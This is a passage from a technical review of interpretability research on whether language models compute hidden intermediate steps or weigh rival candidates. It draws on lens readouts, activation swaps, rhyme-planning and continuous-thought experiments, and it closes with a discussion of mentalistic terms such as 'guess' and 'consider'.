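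The repair rates are generous because a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, and some might disturb the computation in a way that happens to produce the right answer. It would therefore help to know how often the best pair produces a particular wrong answer, such as the spouse of a different musician. Biran and colleagues note that back-patching isn't a practical method yet, because nobody knows in advance which pair will work.

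### Replacing the bridge

Swapping the bridge for another word tests its role more directly than erasing it, because the answer should change to a specific new one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports swaps on 50 two-hop prompts. For each, Gurnee and colleagues randomly chose a replacement from the same category as the bridge, such as "ant" for "spider". They exchanged the two words' J-lens components at every token and counted a success only if the answer for the replacement became the model's top output. In the spider example, the top output changed from 8 to 6.

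The swap succeeded on 54 percent of prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are high for such a demanding test. A model that got its answers through shortcuts would not be expected to give the number of legs an ant has. The failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have used a shortcut on those prompts or stored the bridge in a form that the lens vector didn't match.

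All 50 bridges were single tokens, which favours the J-lens. For longer names, the researchers built vectors by averaging the model's states just before it would write a given word. For a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, replacing the vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names didn't produce this change.

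### How much of the bridge the lens captures

The model might also represent the bridge in directions that the J-lens misses. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each bridge without using the lens. For China, they averaged the model's states over prompts that hint at China in different ways and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all bridges. They split the resulting vector into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for about 10 to 15 percent of the vector's variance.

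They then swapped each part separately on 90 prompts.

| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The two words' J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-lens part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-lens part held at its original values | 6% |

The remainder was by far the larger part, but swapping it had less than half the effect. Even that effect may depend on the J-lens directions, because later layers could read "France" from the swapped remainder and write it back into them. To prevent this, the researchers fixed the J-lens amounts at their values from the unedited run, and the success rate fell from 28 to 6 percent (last row).

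This is good evidence that later layers rely mainly on the J-lens part to find the answer. It doesn't show that the remainder would be useless on its own, because fixing the J-lens amounts kept the original country in the state. The model had China in one part and France in the other, and it usually answered for the country in the J-lens part.

The J-lens part combines 25 word vectors, so it could include words for China's attributes, such as its capital. Such words can't have added much, because the vectors for the two country names alone worked equally well.

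### Whether the bridge already contains the answer

A swap could also work because the bridge's vector contains some of the answer. Suppose the vector for "spider" overlaps with the vector for "8" by 0.3, and "ant" overlaps with "6" by the same amount. Replacing 2 units of "spider" with 2 units of "ant" would also replace 0.6 units of "8" with 0.6 units of "6". The output could change from "8" to "6" even if no later layer looked up the number of legs.

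Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the bridges or the answers over different ranges of layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the bridge swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth. If the bridge swap worked only through overlap with the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. The model evidently uses the bridge at layers where changing the answer directly doesn't yet have the same effect.

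Nanda's worry about the capital of the country that makes champagne also has a subtler version. The model might have a general direction for "Frenchness" that is part of both France and Paris:

$$v_{\text{France}} \approx v_{\text{French}} + v_{\text{country}} \qquad v_{\text{Paris}} \approx v_{\text{French}} + v_{\text{capital}}$$

The word "champagne" would supply Frenchness, the words "capital city" would supply the idea of a capital, and the two would add up to Paris. The model could work out both parts at the same time, without identifying France first. Replacing France with China would still change the answer to Beijing, because it would replace Frenchness with Chineseness.

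But replacing Paris with Beijing would make the same exchange, so the two swaps should work about equally well at the same layers. They don't in the middle layers, which is evidence against the shared direction as a general explanation. It may still apply to some questions, since Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B included prompts on which the two swaps worked about equally well.

The objection is also more plausible for some topics than for others. Countries and their capitals appear in similar contexts, so their vectors could easily share a component. It is less obvious why the vectors for "spider" and "8" would share one. Arithmetic is an even better test, because the same intermediate number can lead to different answers.

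### Three steps in a calculation

The researchers gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completed with 49. The calculation has two unspoken intermediate results, 21 and 42. None of the three numbers appeared in the J-lens readout in the first third of the model, but then all three began to rise in the ranking. 21 reached the top at about 71 percent of the model's depth, followed by 42 about eight percentage points later and 49 in the last few layers.

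To check this order without the lens, they averaged the model's states over many calculations with a given intermediate result. They used the difference between two such averages to replace 21 or 42 with another number at a single layer. Replacing 21 changed the answer when done at around 71 percent of the depth, but not much earlier or later. Replacing 42 worked at around 79 percent, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers. Each number affected the answer at about the depth where the lens first ranked it highly.

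In Sonnet 4.5, they swapped J-lens components for the same calculation:

| Swap | Calculation that remains | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 to 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| 42 to 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| "doubled" to "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

Each swap made the predicted answer the model's top output. The two swaps to 63 inserted the same number but produced different answers. If the vector for 63 contained an answer, it would have pushed the model towards that answer both times. Later layers must therefore have applied different operations to 63, depending on which number it had replaced.

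Swapping 4 or 17, which appear in the prompt, had almost no effect. The model seems to do the first addition in a form that the J-lens doesn't capture, and to use a form it can decode from 21 onward. This might also explain why swaps of small numbers failed in the simple questions described earlier. Those numbers also came from the prompt, whereas the model computed 21 and 42.

Other models often don't compute such results in advance. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave nine open models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Before the models began writing out their reasoning, linear probes recovered the value of B with at most 67 percent accuracy and the value of A with at most 26 percent. After they began, the best accuracy was above 93 percent for both.

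The two results are compatible. The nine models had between 3 and 34 billion parameters, and their prompts included worked examples with written steps, so the models did not need to find the answer in advance. Opus had to answer immediately. Its calculation shows that a large model can do several steps in one pass, but not that models usually do so when they can write the steps down.

### A lens that skips the middle step

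Whether the bridge appears in a readout also depends on the lens. On the prompt where Mars leads to "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments such as "vah" below 58 percent of the model's depth. The tuned lens ranked "red" first well before that depth.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens can use early signals to predict what kind of word the answer will be, and then outputs the most likely word of that kind. In their comparison of six sets of prompts, the tuned lens found almost none of the intermediates in two sets. In both, the next token at the decoded position was an uninformative full stop or line break. A lens that mainly predicts the next token would do badly in these cases.

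The vectors built for longer names also sometimes showed the answer too early. Like the tuned lens, they come from fitting a predictor to upcoming words, although in a different way. The early answers therefore probably come from optimizing for prediction, not from a peculiarity of the tuned lens.

The choice of lens can thus change how someone interprets a readout. Someone using the J-lens might mistake "Mars" for an answer that the model rejected. Someone using the tuned lens might conclude that the model settled on "red" early, although the lens may only be predicting something the model has yet to compute.

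In all three Claude models, swaps along the J-lens's directions changed the answer to the predicted one substantially more often than swaps along either other lens's directions. On two-hop prompts, deleting the J-lens direction for the bridge also changed the model's output about twice as much.

### Deleting the words that the lens can read

If models generally need decodable intermediates for two-hop questions, deleting them should hurt performance more on those questions than on simpler tasks. The researchers tested this with the ablation described in the discussion of translation, which removes the ten most active J-lens directions at each token but spares the words the model is likely to output. They used three strengths, which differed in how many layers the ablation covered.

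At the highest strength, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Its performance stayed close to normal on MMLU, and on judging sentiment and grammar, picking the odd word out of a list and finding an answer in a given text. It fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on most of the other tasks, including translation, analogies, summaries, sonnets, decoding a simple cipher and TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

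These results don't cleanly separate tasks with a middle step from tasks without one. Performance also fell sharply on TriviaQA, where many questions ask for a single fact. In the tasks where performance held up, the model can choose its answer from the prompt or from a few fixed labels, while most of the tasks where performance fell require it to produce words that the prompt doesn't contain. The ablation's effect may partly reflect that difference.

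The overlap problem from the France and Paris example applies here too, and the researchers' control, which deleted random directions, doesn't rule it out. The swaps are still better evidence that the model uses the bridge.

The MMLU result also bears on deliberation, because multiple-choice questions are the clearest case in which a model has several possible answers. Deleting the most active decodable words hardly affected the model's choices. The ablation, which spared likely outputs, probably left the answer letters intact. But if the model compares the content of the options, it can apparently do so without the ten most active J-lens directions. The comparison may use other representations, such as the scores that Wong and colleagues found at the end of each option.

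### Steps and options

In a two-hop question, the bridge and the answer don't compete, because the model uses the bridge ("spider") to find the answer ("8"). When replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal state changes the answer to 6, it shows that later layers can look up the number of legs for whichever animal is represented there. The swaps are strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate step, but they don't show that it considered "ant" or any other alternative before arriving at "spider".

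A model can still give the bridge as its answer. When Li and colleagues sorted the errors in a sample of 200 questions, the most common type, at 36 percent, was stopping after the first hop. For example, Llama 2 7B answered "France" instead of "Emmanuel Macron" when asked for the head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN holds citizenship.

In such cases, "France" is the step that should lead to the answer, but it also competes with the answer in the final ranking. But the model might simply have failed to look up the head of state, leaving "France" as the strongest word in the hidden state. This would be deliberation only if "Macron" were also present before the final ranking and some later layer responded to the relative strength of the two.

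## Whether two candidates are ever held at once

A model can weigh two words only if its state contains both and a later step depends on how they compare. The two-hop experiments found one unspoken word at each step. Researchers have looked for two at once in tasks that allow more than one word, such as choosing a rhyme, or more than one next step, such as solving a logic puzzle.

### Two rhymes before the line begins

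In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expected Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier Anthropic model, to write a rhyming line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. They asked it for a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

They used features rather than a lens. Features are units in a simplified copy of the model, and each one responds to few texts and often stands for a recognizable concept. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated both.

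Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, reports that when researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the line ended in the injected word 70 percent of the time. In the carrot poem, the edit had an effect only at the line break.

This is good evidence that two candidates can be present at once. The model produced both words itself, and either could end the line. But it doesn't show that the model compared them. The model would also switch to "habit" if it scored each word separately and "rabbit" had scored higher. Lindsey and colleagues measured how the edits changed the words the model wrote. To find a comparison, they would have to check whether suppressing "rabbit" made the "habit" features more active.

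The result may also not be typical, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or their method missed some plans.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* repeats the experiment with the J-lens. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the planned word affects the words leading up to it. However, the researchers chose "light" themselves, so the swap doesn't show that "light" had been a candidate.

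### Plans in other models

Evidence that other models plan their rhymes varies with the model and the test. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Linear probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme in all three families, and more accurately in larger models. But activation patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information at the line break.

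*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found no usable plan in smaller models. It edited features at the line break in every way its authors could find, but the edits didn't change the rhyme in the 8,640 lines it generated. The same edits did change the rhyme when applied just before the rhyming word. The paper suggests that planning begins at some size above 2.6 billion parameters.

Steering results are more favourable. *What's the plan?* reports that adding a direction to a model's state can change its rhyme in many models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) changed the rhyme in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters by reversing the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthening those for another. These findings are compatible with Ma and Rui's, because patching copies a state that the model produced itself, while steering can push a state further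 than the model would. A model may respond to a strong signal at a position where it doesn't normally put one.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also tested whether the plan shapes the words before the rhyme. It took the start of a line written under steering, removed the steering and let the model finish the line. The model still produced the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time. The words written under steering therefore did little to set up the new rhyme, unlike "morning" in the Claude example.

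### Rival diagnoses and a default refusal

Lindsey and colleagues found a second pair of candidates in a medical question. They described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which other symptom to ask about. Its answer was "visual disturbances", a sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active, and features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were active more weakly. After the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's answer changed to decreased appetite, which would fit a gallbladder or bile duct disorder.

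As with the rhymes, both diagnoses were present, and one took over when the other was suppressed. The original answer doesn't require a comparison either, since the model could get from preeclampsia to visual disturbances without using the other diagnosis. In a similar case about heart disease, the researchers say they can't tell whether the model worked out which symptom would separate the two possible diagnoses.

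Their study of refusals comes closer to showing an interaction. They gave the model an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. Some features promoted naming a sport, while "can't answer" features promoted an apology, and the model produced the apology. The "can't answer" features seem to be active by default whenever someone asks the model a question. "Known answer" features suppress them when the name is famous, such as Michael Jordan.

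The researchers tested this by changing one group of features and measuring the other. Activating the "known answer" features for Batkin weakened the "can't answer" features, and the model named a sport, in one case chess. Asked about the researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model had originally given the title of a paper by other people. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features for that question, the "can't answer" features strengthened and the model eventually refused to answer.

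One representation therefore changes how strongly the model represents another, which neither the rhyme examples nor the diagnosis examples showed. But this is closer to one representation suppressing another than to the model comparing the two. The "known answer" features seem to respond to whether a name is familiar, not to whether the model has better reasons to answer than to refuse. That would explain the mistake about Karpathy, whose name the model recognized without knowing the answer. The edits also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so other mechanisms probably contribute.

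### A blend of two countries

The best evidence that a model settles between two alternatives comes from an artificial input. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's input vector with a blend of two:

$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

At α = 0 the input is simply country B, and at α = 1 it is country A. They used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences and measured where the state $h$ lay between the states for the two pure inputs, $h_B$ and $h_A$:

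$$s = \frac{(h-h_B)\cdot(h_A-h_B)}{\lVert h_A-h_B\rVert^2}$$

In the early layers, $s$ rose smoothly with α, so the state reflected the blend. From about 38 percent of the model's depth, $s$ stayed near 0 or 1 and jumped between them at some value of α. For each pair, the researchers then chose the blend that was most evenly balanced on average. In the early layers most sentences gave values near 0.5, but in the middle layers most gave values near 0 or 1, so the model had settled on one country in some sentences and on the other in the rest.

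This result is hard to explain if the model detects each country separately. If it registered any country that made up more than 40 percent of the blend, an even blend would register as both countries. With a threshold of 60 percent, it would register as neither. If the two countries contribute equally long vectors at right angles, both cases give $s$ = 0.5, which was rare in the middle layers. To avoid this, separate detectors would need thresholds that add up to almost exactly 100 percent, even though the balance point varies with the sentence. More likely, strengthening the representation of one country weakens that of the other.

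That makes the experiment evidence of a comparison in a minimal sense, because the outcome depends on the relative strength of the two countries in the input. It still falls short of deliberation. The researchers supplied both alternatives, in a form that never occurs in ordinary text, and the model identifies which word it was given rather than choosing which word to write. A network that restores any damaged input to the nearest familiar word would behave the same way.

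The J-lens didn't show this contest. With a balanced blend, neither country ranked high in the early layers. One of them ranked high by about 38 percent of the depth, where the state also begins to settle on one country. Someone who read only the decoded words would see one country appear, with no sign of a second candidate.

### Repeat or switch

Gurnee and colleagues also looked at a choice between two strategies. They showed Claude a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. They asked it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, and to answer with one letter.

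The model chose A when told it was happy and B when told it was sad. In the middle layers, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" and "continuation" at the end of the happy prompt, and "switch" and "change" at the end of the sad prompt. When the researchers swapped the two sets of words, the choice flipped in both directions.

The strategy is therefore an intermediate result that the model uses. Both prompts named both strategies, so the lens wasn't just repeating words from the text. But only the fitting strategy was strongly present, so the readout gives no evidence that the two competed. The model may have learned that people repeat what makes them happy and change what makes them sad, which would lead it to one strategy without weighing the other.

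A prompt with mixed evidence, such as a slightly disappointing outcome after a run of good ones, would be a better test. If both strategies then appeared, the researchers could test whether strengthening one weakens the other.

### How many concepts a state can hold

The absence of a second strategy would mean little if the J-lens could show only one concept at a time. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words the model had read so far ranked among the lens's top 25 tokens in at least one layer, but only one or two did in a single layer.

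The results were very different for related words. After the model had read only "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". A few words into a list from one category, the readouts contained nearly all 80 words, including those the model had not yet read. The researchers conclude that the model represents the category, and the lens prints this as the category's members. Several related words in a readout may therefore come from one concept rather than several candidates.

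Two unrelated concepts can also share a state if the prompt asks for both. In another experiment, the prompt told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals while copying a sentence. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed words for both topics. When a word for one topic was among the top ten tokens, a word for the other was too 46 percent of the time. In a control that took the two topics from separate prompts, the figure was 53 percent, so neither topic seemed to have much effect on the other.

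The result changed when the researchers replaced the animals with a calculation, 3² − 2. The fruits and the answer shared a token only 9 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent in the control. A calculation seems to keep other content out of the states it occupies. This is a form of competition, but the fruit and the number weren't rival answers to the same question, so the model may have placed them at different tokens without comparing them.

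### Forty and its neighbours

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to count the characters in each line of a text without writing the number down. At the end of a line with 40 characters, the J-lens showed "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". These numbers could be rival answers, a sign that the count is uncertain, or words with similar vectors.

Similarity between the words fits the round numbers best. Someone who isn't sure whether a line has 40 or 41 characters has little reason to suspect 50. But "thirty", "forty" and "fifty" are the same kind of word, so their vectors probably overlap. A state that contained only "forty" would then raise the scores of the other two, just as France raised the score for Paris in the toy example.

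The model's uncertainty about the width may also contribute. In a larger test with Claude Opus 4.5, the numbers at the top of the readout matched the true width 14 to 56 percent of the time, depending on how the prompt worded the request. But those figures measure the readout's accuracy, and Claude's own answers were nearly always right when it was asked for the width in the line-length experiment described earlier. If the neighbours reflect uncertainty, they should rank higher on the few lines whose width the model gets wrong.

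Even so, a model can represent an uncertain count without representing rival numbers. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining one set of features for a sum near 92 with another for a sum ending in 5, which gives 95. A lens applied to the "near 92" features alone might print 91, 92 and 93, although those features represent only a rough size. The two sets are active together, but they are parts of one answer and don't compete.

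The swap experiment with line lengths doesn't show whether the model holds two candidates at once, because it replaced all the numbers in the forties together. Sparse decomposition would be a good first step. If "forty" alone were enough to rebuild the state, the neighbouring numbers would reflect only their overlap with "forty". If 39 and 41 were also required, the researchers could weaken "forty" and check whether later layers strengthen 41 by more than normalization would.

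### Searching several paths in one vector

Some models reason in vectors instead of words, which might let them follow several possibilities at once. When an ordinary model writes out its reasoning, it has to choose one word at each step. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) removed the need to choose a word with a method called Coconut. The model uses its final state at one position, which they call a continuous thought, directly as the input for the next.

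The researchers first trained GPT-2 on written solutions, then replaced the written steps with continuous thoughts, one step at a time. The main test was ProsQA, a set of puzzles about made-up categories. In a simple example, every dax is both a wug and a zug, every wug is a blicket, and Rex is a dax. The question is whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. The model can go from "dax" to either "wug" or "zug", but only "wug" leads to the answer.

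Hao and colleagues claim that one continuous thought can hold both "wug" and "zug", and that later thoughts gradually eliminate the wrong path. This would resemble breadth-first search, which extends every open path by one step before extending any of them further. The model's accuracy on ProsQA rose as it used more continuous thoughts, and was higher than that of a model trained to write its steps. To see what a thought contained, Hao and colleagues made the model switch back to words partway through.

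If the next word is "wug" with 60 percent probability and "zug" with 40 percent, this could mean that the model is following both paths or that it hasn't yet selected one. In a real parallel search, the next thought would have to contain what follows from each word.

*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) gives theoretical support for the claim. It analyzes a simplified two-layer transformer that has to find which points in a network it can reach, and shows that training can lead the model to give similar weights to several plausible paths because it can't yet distinguish the right one. At least in this setting, then, a model can learn to keep paths in parallel. However, it could do this without comparing them, by extending every path and reporting which target it reached.

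Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested whether trained Coconut models need their continuous thoughts by removing them and measuring accuracy on ProsQA. For the small models they trained from scratch, they used a simplified version of ProsQA.

| Model | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, already trained on text | 99.0% | 99.0% |
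| SmolLM2-135M, already trained on text | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, already trained on text | 100% | 100% |
| 2 layers, trained from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 4 layers, trained from scratch | 96.2% | 16.0% |
| 8 layers, trained from scratch | 95.2% | 53.0% |
| 12 layers, trained from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

GPT-2 didn't need the thoughts to reach its answer. When the researchers decoded them, the final answer dominated from the first thought onward, but in a version of GPT-2 trained to write its steps, the correct next step dominated until near the end. The researchers conclude that the Coconut model finds the answer while reading the question and then copies it from thought to thought. This is strong evidence against parallel search in GPT-2, the model on which the original claim was based.

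The models trained from scratch did depend on their continuous thoughts, and decoding showed the correct next step alongside other possible ones. This is the best experimental evidence that continuous thoughts can hold alternatives. Removing the thoughts lowered accuracy to 13.8 percent, but that doesn't show that the alternatives matter, because the edit removed everything else in the thoughts too. The drop may also exaggerate how much the models need the thoughts. If each puzzle offers two answers, guessing would score about 50 percent, so the lower score suggests that the edit disrupted the models in other ways.

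Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that earlier training on text matters because it teaches models to commit to one word in their last layers. Coconut takes its thoughts from the top layer, where a model trained on text may already have dropped the alternatives.

Two other papers add weaker evidence. According to *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026), a standard Coconut model's thoughts can stop matching the written steps they replaced. If the model stops thinking early, it may give the final answer instead of the remaining steps. This makes it harder to learn what a thought contains by switching the model back to words, so the paper proposes a change to the training meant to restore the match.

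*Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments in which Coconut and a related method, CODI, gained nothing from training on several valid solutions to the same problem. This could mean that the models cannot follow several paths at once, or that one solution was enough to learn the task.

### Feeding a model two tokens at once

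A method called Soft Thinking creates the mixture directly, without extra training. At each step, it averages the input vectors of all the likely words, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the average back into the model instead of a single chosen word.

In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model follows more than one word in such a mixture. They looked for steps in the reasoning of the open model QwQ-32B where the two most likely tokens led to very different continuations. They blended the two tokens, giving the first a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4, and compared the logit lens's top tokens for the blend with those for each token alone.

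In the first two or three layers, the readout for the blend came to resemble the readouts for both tokens. It then grew closer to the first token's readout until it contained all of that readout's top tokens, while it overlapped less with the second token's readout. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model starts on both paths and then drops one.

The later layers are better evidence for this conclusion than the early ones, where the logit lens is least reliable. The model receives the blend as a mixture of two tokens, so an early state might resemble both simply because the layers have hardly changed it yet. That resemblance would not show that the model was following two lines of reasoning.

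The experiment also can't show why the first token wins, because that token had the larger weight and the model had also given it a higher probability in that context. Giving the first token a weight of 0.4 and the second 0.6 could separate these explanations. The blended countries provide some evidence on this, because the sentence could determine which country won when the mixture was balanced.

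Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also studied Soft Thinking in QwQ-32B. They replaced the mixture with its most likely token and found that the model's states hardly changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. This is only weak evidence about parallel reasoning, because most of the mixtures put nearly all their weight on one token. Their average entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread, was 0.18 nats, about the same as for two tokens with weights of 96 and 4 percent. The 0.6 and 0.4 blend is a much better test of parallel reasoning.

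The practical results suggest the same thing. Averaged over eight sets of problems, Soft Thinking did worse than ordinary random sampling in all three models that Wu and colleagues tried, but it improved when they added randomness to the mixtures. The improvement would make sense if each run follows mainly one path, since randomness lets different runs follow different ones.

### Steps in sequence and layers in a loop

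Even if a model can't follow several paths, it might use its continuous thoughts to carry out one step after another. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested this with CODI, which trains a model to reach the same internal state before its answer as a version that writes out its steps. Their main model was a small transformer with three layers, and its task was to repeat a calculation:

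$$s_1 = x_1 \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

For the inputs 7, 3 and 4, the first result is 7, the second is 7 × 3 + 1 = 22, and the third is 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which becomes 39 after subtracting 50. The logit lens decoded the second result, here 22, from all six of the model's continuous thoughts, with average probabilities between 0.36 and 0.71.

To see which thoughts mattered, Liang and Pan changed the second input and then restored the original state at one position. Restoring it at the first thought recovered about 80 percent of the answers, and restoring it in the earlier layers of the second thought recovered about 70 percent. Restoring it at the third thought or any later one recovered none, even though a number could still be decoded from those thoughts.

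The model represented all the intermediate results when a calculation took two or three steps, but with four or more, usually only the last one or two could be decoded. These experiments don't show the model holding or comparing rival candidates, because each step has only one correct result. They do make long parallel searches in such a model less plausible, since it didn't reliably represent every step of even one path. But the model was tiny, and keeping alternatives would not have helped with its task.

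Depth-recurrent (or looped) transformers can also reason without words, by passing the state through the same layers several times before producing a token. A rival candidate could in principle be present after one pass and gone after the next. Lu and colleagues decoded such a model in 2025, and Liang and Pan cite that work for finding that probes give inconsistent results in looped transformers. A word that appears on one pass and disappears on the next is therefore poor evidence of a rejected candidate, because the decoder may fit one state better than the other.

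Looped models would still suit the test of strengthening one candidate and measuring its rival, because an experimenter could measure the rival at the same point in the loop on every pass.

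## What words such as guess, consider and overthink claim

Researchers mostly describe readouts in words for human thought, such as "guess", "consider" and "overthink". These words are easy to follow, but they imply things about the model that nobody has measured.

In the 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized programmers for a similar habit, naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. He argued that calling a program's main loop UNDERSTAND assumes what the program was supposed to show. He suggested calling the loop something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood anything.

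Writers can also describe a readout by what was measured. Replacing "GPT-2 considered 'million'" with "'million' ranked first when someone decoded a middle layer" makes it much less tempting to conclude that GPT-2 changed its mind.

### What each term adds

| Term | What it implies beyond the measurement | Neutral paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | The model has an answer that it would give if it had to stop | A common word ranks first when a trained lens decodes an early layer |
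| Belief | The model treats something as true, whatever the task | A decoder can recover this information from the state |
| Consider, deliberate | The model compares at least two options | Several possible answers rank high, and their order changes between layers |
| Overthink | Further processing spoils an answer the model had reached | A middle layer's readout is right more often than the output |
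| Think in English | The model needs the English word to reach the foreign one | English words outrank their translations in the middle layers |
| Workspace | Many processes share one small store and compete to enter it | A small set of decodable directions affects many kinds of task |

Some of these implications fail in experiments. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's state, Claude named the wrong language but went on writing fluent Spanish. Saying that Claude believed the text was French explains the wrong answer but not the continued Spanish, since we would expect a belief to affect everything a model does with a text.

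Saying that a model "overthinks" implies that it would answer better if stopped earlier, and that further work on the answer does the harm. The first claim held for GPT-J, which gave better answers to misleading prompts when Halawi and colleagues decoded it at a middle layer. The second is doubtful, because the harm came from late attention heads, some of which copy wrong labels from the prompt, rather than from further work on the answer.

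Most of the experiments that could settle whether models "deliberate" or "think in English" have not been done. Researchers have rarely tested whether strengthening one candidate answer weakens another, and nobody has replaced only the English-specific part of a decoded word's representation.

### From written reasoning to middle layers

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the most forceful recent version of McDermott's complaint, but about a different kind of text: the tokens that a model writes before its answer. They argue against calling these tokens "thoughts" or "reasoning traces". They ask whether the written steps lead logically to the solution, not whether the tokens resemble human reasoning.

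Their best evidence comes from small transformers trained to find paths through mazes. The training text included the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. Since A* follows fixed rules, a program can check every step the model writes. Valid steps were only loosely correlated with correct paths, especially on mazes unlike those in training.

The researchers then trained models on swapped search records, pairing each maze with the record from a different maze. These models found paths at least as well as those trained on correct records. Accuracy fell only when the training text mixed correct and swapped records. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that a consistent pattern may matter more than what the steps mean.

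This shows that intermediate tokens can help a model without meaning what a reader thinks they mean, but not that this is usual in models trained on ordinary text. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) reports an experiment that blocked a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's attention to individual steps in the additions it wrote out. In the fully trained version, blocking attention to statements about carried digits changed the model's later predictions more than blocking attention to random statements did. In that case at least, the model seems to use what the steps contain.

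Kambhampati and colleagues limit their argument to whether written tokens can inform users, and exempt research on how the tokens help the model. Experiments that swap a decoded word and predict the new answer are closer to that exempted research. A direction could affect the output without meaning what its label suggests, just as the swapped search records helped even though they described the wrong maze. A successful swap makes such a mismatch unlikely, because the new answer has to fit the new word.

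The objection applies fully when someone simply reads a list of decoded words as a story. It may even be stronger there, because a decoded word depends on the lens as well as the model, unlike a written token, which is the model's own output.

The developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 highlighted an "aha moment" in its written reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a model has no internal state for such a moment to change, and that the next pass differs only by one extra token in the text. This argument doesn't carry over to the middle layers. The text does determine all the model's vectors, but one extra token can still produce very different vectors at its own position, and later positions can use them. It's still unknown whether these vectors represent a discovered mistake, but decoding and swaps could help answer that.

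The group also studied people who couldn't check the model's answers. Showing them the intermediate tokens, or a summary, made them more likely to accept wrong answers. Decoded words could easily have the same effect, particularly with a caption about what the model was "considering".

### When a mental term makes correct predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives a good argument for using mental terms in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He proposes that we can treat something as having beliefs and goals whenever doing so reliably predicts its behaviour. A chess player, for example, can expect a computer to protect its queen without knowing how the computer is programmed. Dennett holds that a system we can reliably predict this way really does have beliefs, and that there is no further fact to discover about whether it has them.

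Some descriptions of language models pass this test. After "spider" is swapped for "ant", the description "the model now takes the animal to be an ant" correctly predicts the answer 6. A description in terms of vectors would be longer and no more useful for predicting the answer.

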